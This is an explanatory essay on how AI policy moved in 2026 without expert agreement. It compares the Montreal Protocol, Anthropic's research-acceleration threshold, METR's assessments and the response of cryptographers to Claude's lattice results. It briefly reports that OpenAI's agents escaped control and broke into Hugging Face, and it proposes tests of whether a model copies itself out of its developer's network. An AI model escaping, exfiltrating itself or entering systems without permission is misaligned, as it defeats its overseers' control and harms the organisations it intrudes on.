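California acted first. Around 9 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of the bills that OpenAI had endorsed, which create a system for approving independent assessors of AI and set standards for auditors. When he signed the bills, he mentioned the researchers' warnings. But the legislature had passed both before Coxon resigned, so the resignation could have influenced only the governor's decision.

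In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. He was still calling for a ban in early December, and his proposal had not become law. Relations with China changed a little, despite Bessent's objection. Axios reported in September that the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for discussing incidents. In November President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details.

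That month the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, but mostly on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had decided few votes outside some local contests, but that strong AI laws had become much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign them. If Congress passes such laws, many of their supporters will have been thinking about data centres rather than extinction.

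The companies changed less than their statements suggested they might. The testing group METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and feared that the way OpenAI handled the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety.

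People with opposing views did unite behind one narrow claim. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company", and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories included safety researchers and people who wanted AI to advance faster.

Policy therefore moved without expert agreement, but mainly towards audits, incident reports and talks, which people can support whether or not they expect a catastrophe. It moved much less on how fast to develop AI, the question that divided experts most. The clearest slowdown was OpenAI's partial pause in August, which came after its own agents had escaped, not after a display of ability. A single pause is weak evidence, but it suggests that a failure can change a company's behaviour in a way that an impressive result does not.

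### The ozone treaty

On other occasions, too, governments have acted before scientists agreed. The best-known case is the protection of the ozone layer, which shields life from the Sun's ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrial countries to halving their use of CFCs before the end of the century.

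Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, stressed in his 1991 history *Ozone Diplomacy* how much was still uncertain when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Scientists had not yet shown that CFCs were thinning the ozone layer worldwide. British researchers had reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, but experts disagreed about whether chemicals, air currents or the Sun had caused it. An aircraft expedition announced its first strong evidence that CFCs were responsible two weeks after the signing. In March 1988 a large scientific review reported that ozone was also declining over much of the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised to stop making them. In 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely.

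The Antarctic ozone hole was a kind of warning shot, though historians differ over how much it mattered. Benedick wrote that the negotiators set it aside because nobody could yet explain it. The political scientist Karen Litfin argued in her 1994 book *Ozone Discourses* that the hole still created a sense of crisis, which helped those who wanted to act early. If she is right, a frightening event can help produce a treaty even while experts disagree about its cause.

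AI is a harder case than ozone. By 1987 most atmospheric scientists accepted that ever-growing emissions of CFCs would eventually damage the ozone layer, and disagreed mainly about how much and how soon. AI experts still disagree about whether there is a serious danger at all. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs and could hope to sell substitutes, whereas AI companies have no obvious substitute for more capable AI. Governments could also measure CFCs by the tonne, but there is no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is.

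The negotiators could sign the treaty before they agreed on how large the danger was, because it required governments to review its limits regularly in light of new science. A country that doubted the worst forecasts could accept a first cut without committing to further ones.

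## Agreeing in advance on what would count

Before he wrote his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky attended a conference panel where most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, more tentatively than the panel had spoken about AGI. One said a robot could not put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other said AI could not score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test on which the best recent result was between 50% and 60%.

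A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers can interpret only if they know something about the world. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the word "it" means the trophy. If "big" is replaced with "small", "it" means the suitcase. A program that guesses gets half of the schemas right.

The Winograd forecast held. A program reached about 70% within months, but language models did not pass 90% until 2019, after the two years had run out. It is harder to say when robots became able to empty a dishwasher. By early 2026 companies had filmed robots doing this without help, but a film shows a single success, and the panellist had not said how reliable the robot must be or whether it had to work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

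Yudkowsky cared more about the silence than the answers. He argued that anyone who knows what AI cannot do in ten years should have a list ready of things it cannot do in two. He also gave the panel some credit, since most of them knew their field well enough to see how hard the question was. (Demis Hassabis was there too, and might have told DeepMind to try whatever they named.)

But he had not asked what they would conclude if they turned out to be wrong, so when language models passed 90%, nobody on the panel was committed to expecting AGI any sooner. A better question would also cover what the feat would show, what people should then do, and how much time they would have left to do it. One AI researcher, asked what would change their mind about the danger, said that an AI would have to take control of a data centre, by which point it might be too late to respond.

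### A demonstration with an agreed meaning

Some people who worry about AI want to put this kind of question to politicians and military leaders. The organisers would first describe an experiment, such as putting a model inside a copy of its developer's network to see whether it tries to get past the security and copy itself out. The official would say whether the model's success would convince them that something had to be done, and ideally promise a particular measure. The organisers would then run the experiment.

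The main advantage of agreeing in advance is that objections come early. People dismissed many earlier demonstrations of AI misbehaviour because the tests were contrived. An official who raises that objection beforehand gives the organisers a chance to design a fairer test, and finds it harder to raise a new objection afterwards.

An honest agreement also has to specify what a failure would mean. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous and a 20% chance that the demonstration will succeed. She says success would raise her estimate of the danger to 30%. Failure must then lower it to 5%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her current 10% (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%). If the organisers quietly try twenty experiments and show her only the one that works, they are very unlikely to fail the test she agreed to.

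### Anthropic's threshold

AI companies have made agreements of this kind about their own models. In these threshold commitments, a company promises to take a specified measure if a specified capability or event appears. Anthropic published its commitments, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

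In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for the company's safety work, and rules for publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it was keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent.

The policy still included a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold's two conditions in the version of the policy that took effect in July. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is AI doing research rather than, for instance, faster growth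 in computing power.

Events soon tested the threshold. The table combines METR's estimate with Anthropic's statements, as reported by Cotra, Brinsa (*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), and Zinner (*Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Where | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
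| August | The private version of that report | The best estimate is just under 2, but more than 2 is plausible |
| Early November | Anthropic's share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before |
| 9 November | Anthropic's report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
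| 10 November | The amended prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold, judging by expected models and its overall rate of progress |

Zinner points out that Anthropic's two seemingly contradictory November conclusions can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

METR thought the August report was too reassuring. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

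### How good was the estimate?

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's team spent 11 weeks on its own assessment, studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The main public evidence is an index that combines models' scores on many tests. If the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by 20 points a year since, the pace of progress has doubled.

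The answer depends on choices the policy's definition does not specify. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. The tests mostly have clear answers, so the results may be weak evidence about messier work. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason on both safety and commercial grounds, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word.

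Even people who accepted the estimate disagreed about how much it mattered. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, called the estimate the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She argued that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' speed.

Her argument starts from the fact that AI improves through better methods and more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast for AI to improve twice as fast overall. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model these matter equally, so with a fixed amount of computing power, the rate at which methods improve grows with the square root of the work. Doubling that rate therefore takes four times the work, and tripling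 it takes nine times.

Cotra then raised her estimate to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. The closeness of these figures is limited evidence, because Cotra's depends heavily on the assumption that work and computing power matter equally. METR (2026) had also warned about evidence from staff, concluding in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because people answer such questions poorly.

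The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also thought the situation grim but barely changed his forecast, because he had already expected something similar. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x that year. Mowshowitz told readers who were now greatly changing their views that they were probably right to, but that their earlier estimates had been mistaken.

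### What the definition settled

With the threshold, everyone was answering the same question. Because it was a stated factor of two, METR could calculate 1.97 and object to how Anthropic had described it, and Anthropic then had to state its position to investors. Without a threshold, Anthropic could have said that AI was helping a lot and critics that it was helping alarmingly, and nobody could have shown either to be wrong.

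The definition did not settle whether the speed-up had already happened. METR thought it probably had, while Anthropic based its decision on what it expected. There is a good case for counting expectations, because a company that waits until it has measured a dangerous speed-up may have little time left. But outsiders can check a measurement more easily than an expectation, so Anthropic kept a good deal of control over when to announce that it had met the threshold.

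It also settled very little about what to do next. Under the earlier policy, the next question would have been whether Anthropic's safeguards were good enough for it to continue. By November the company no longer promised to stop on its own if they were not. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless its competitors do.

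Anthropic's position is defensible, because a pause by one company could give the lead to a less careful one. But a commitment that depends on competitors is much weaker when they have not agreed to it. Here, agreeing in advance brought people close to a shared answer about the capability and left them as divided as before about how to respond.

### How cryptographers responded

Three weeks later, another AI result drew a much more orderly response. On 30 November, Anthropic published mathematical findings about lattice cryptography, made with unreleased Claude models. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported that the findings included a new theoretical attack for quantum computers.

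A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. To break a lattice code, an attacker must solve a problem such as finding the grid point closest to a given position, which seems extremely hard. Organisations are adopting these codes because a large quantum computer could break many codes that now protect the internet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardised two of them, ML-KEM for exchanging secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures.

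The new attack changes how quickly the work grows as a certain kind of lattice gets larger. Suppose that breaking a code of size n takes 2ⁿ steps. Going from 256 to 512 then multiplies the work by 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. If the code takes n raised to the power log₂ n steps instead, the same change takes the work from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, which is only about 130,000 times as much. The new attack's cost grows in roughly this second way. (The example shows only the growth, as the real attack costs vastly more at every size.)

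A newspaper could accurately have reported either that AI had undermined an assumption behind the new codes or that nobody's data was in danger. But the cryptographers had a joint assessment ready on the day of publication, because Anthropic had shown the results to several of them two weeks earlier. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack does not threaten the two standards at present. Even against their smallest versions, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which is more than a 1 followed by 300 zeros. More secure versions of the standards also add components of size 256 rather than making each component larger, so the faster growth does not apply to them directly.

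The group still expected others to improve the attack soon. It recommended that organisations keep moving to the new codes, because the old ones would be far easier for a quantum computer to break. It advised them to choose the highest security level they could, combine codes that rely on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace a broken code quickly. It also asked AI companies to report which codes their models had failed to break and how much effort had gone into trying, to help people judge how much a single success means.

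The next day *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) gave a security company's guidance for people who use the standards. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards, but it urged organisations to move to the new codes faster. Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and others also called for a faster move, according to *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026). The hurry was due both to the lattice findings and to a separate warning that the US National Security Agency had issued that week.

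### What that field had ready

The standards had names and fixed sizes, so cryptographers did not have to decide what the result was about. They already measured a code's strength by how much computing an attacker would need. A plan to replace the old codes was under way, so "continue, but faster" made sense as an instruction. People knew whose judgement to wait for. NIST had an interest in defending its own standards, but the review group reached a similar conclusion separately, and Anthropic had published the mathematics for anyone to check.

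An earlier case comes from cryptography, where everyone who enters a contest to set a standard accepts beforehand that a good enough attack disqualifies a candidate. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard and that had survived two rounds of expert review. According to *AI Cryptanalysis / Post-Quantum Standards*, HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the attack became public, but they had already had weeks to check the attack because Anthropic told them about it in June. The protein-prediction contest CASP also had scoring rules fixed in advance, but no agreement on what anyone should do about a high score.

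AI risk has much less of this in place. Unlike the ozone negotiators, the people trying to manage it have no agreed unit of danger and no obvious substitute. The judges are also less independent. A standards agency does not need a code's designer to approve its verdict, but Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review of another part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed this right in the review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted nothing from it.

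The comparison is still a little unfair to AI researchers. The cryptographers only had to judge whether one attack threatened particular codes, not agree on what Claude's ability to find it implied about AI. They might have been as divided as everyone else on that question.

### How a threshold can fail

A company that writes its own threshold can rewrite it. Anthropic's policy went from version 1.0 to version 3.4 in less than three years. After the October 2024 revision, the chief executive and another company official could propose changes for the board to approve, in consultation with a trust that helps to oversee the company, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Some changes are useful because they make it easier for outsiders to check a company's claims. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic clarified its definition of the research threshold after readers found it unclear, and said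 that the substance had not changed significantly. Dropping a promise to pause, by contrast, changes what the company must do. Rules set by a legislature or by an agreement between companies would be harder for any one company to change, but also harder to correct.

A model can also meet a measure without having the ability or posing the danger that people cared about. Researchers designed Winograd schemas to test common sense, yet in 2020, a year after language models passed 90% on them, GPT-3 still gave absurd answers about everyday situations. A doubling on well-defined tests might similarly overstate how much faster AI is becoming able to run a company or a war.

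The opposite mistake, setting a threshold too high, may be worse. In its May review, METR objected that Anthropic's argument about automated research overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. If a company waits for full automation, the danger could grow before any threshold is met. Several lower thresholds would help, but each would cause more false alarms, and people might learn to ignore the alarms.

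Finally, the danger may be one that nobody listed. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticizes the 2024 version for not covering a model copying itself out of the company's computers, beyond a brief note that autonomous replication might need attention. Anthropic's August 2026 report covered AI acting on its own, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons, but it left cyberattacks out of its main list of dangers, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that same month. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the omission odd.

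One remedy is to list outcomes instead of the ways they might happen. A company could promise to stop training its most advanced models whenever one of them gains access to another organisation's systems without permission, however it does so. This promise would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, even if nobody had foreseen how the agents would get out. Someone outside the company would still need to decide when the promise applied, since its wording could cover both a minor intrusion and a serious loss of control.
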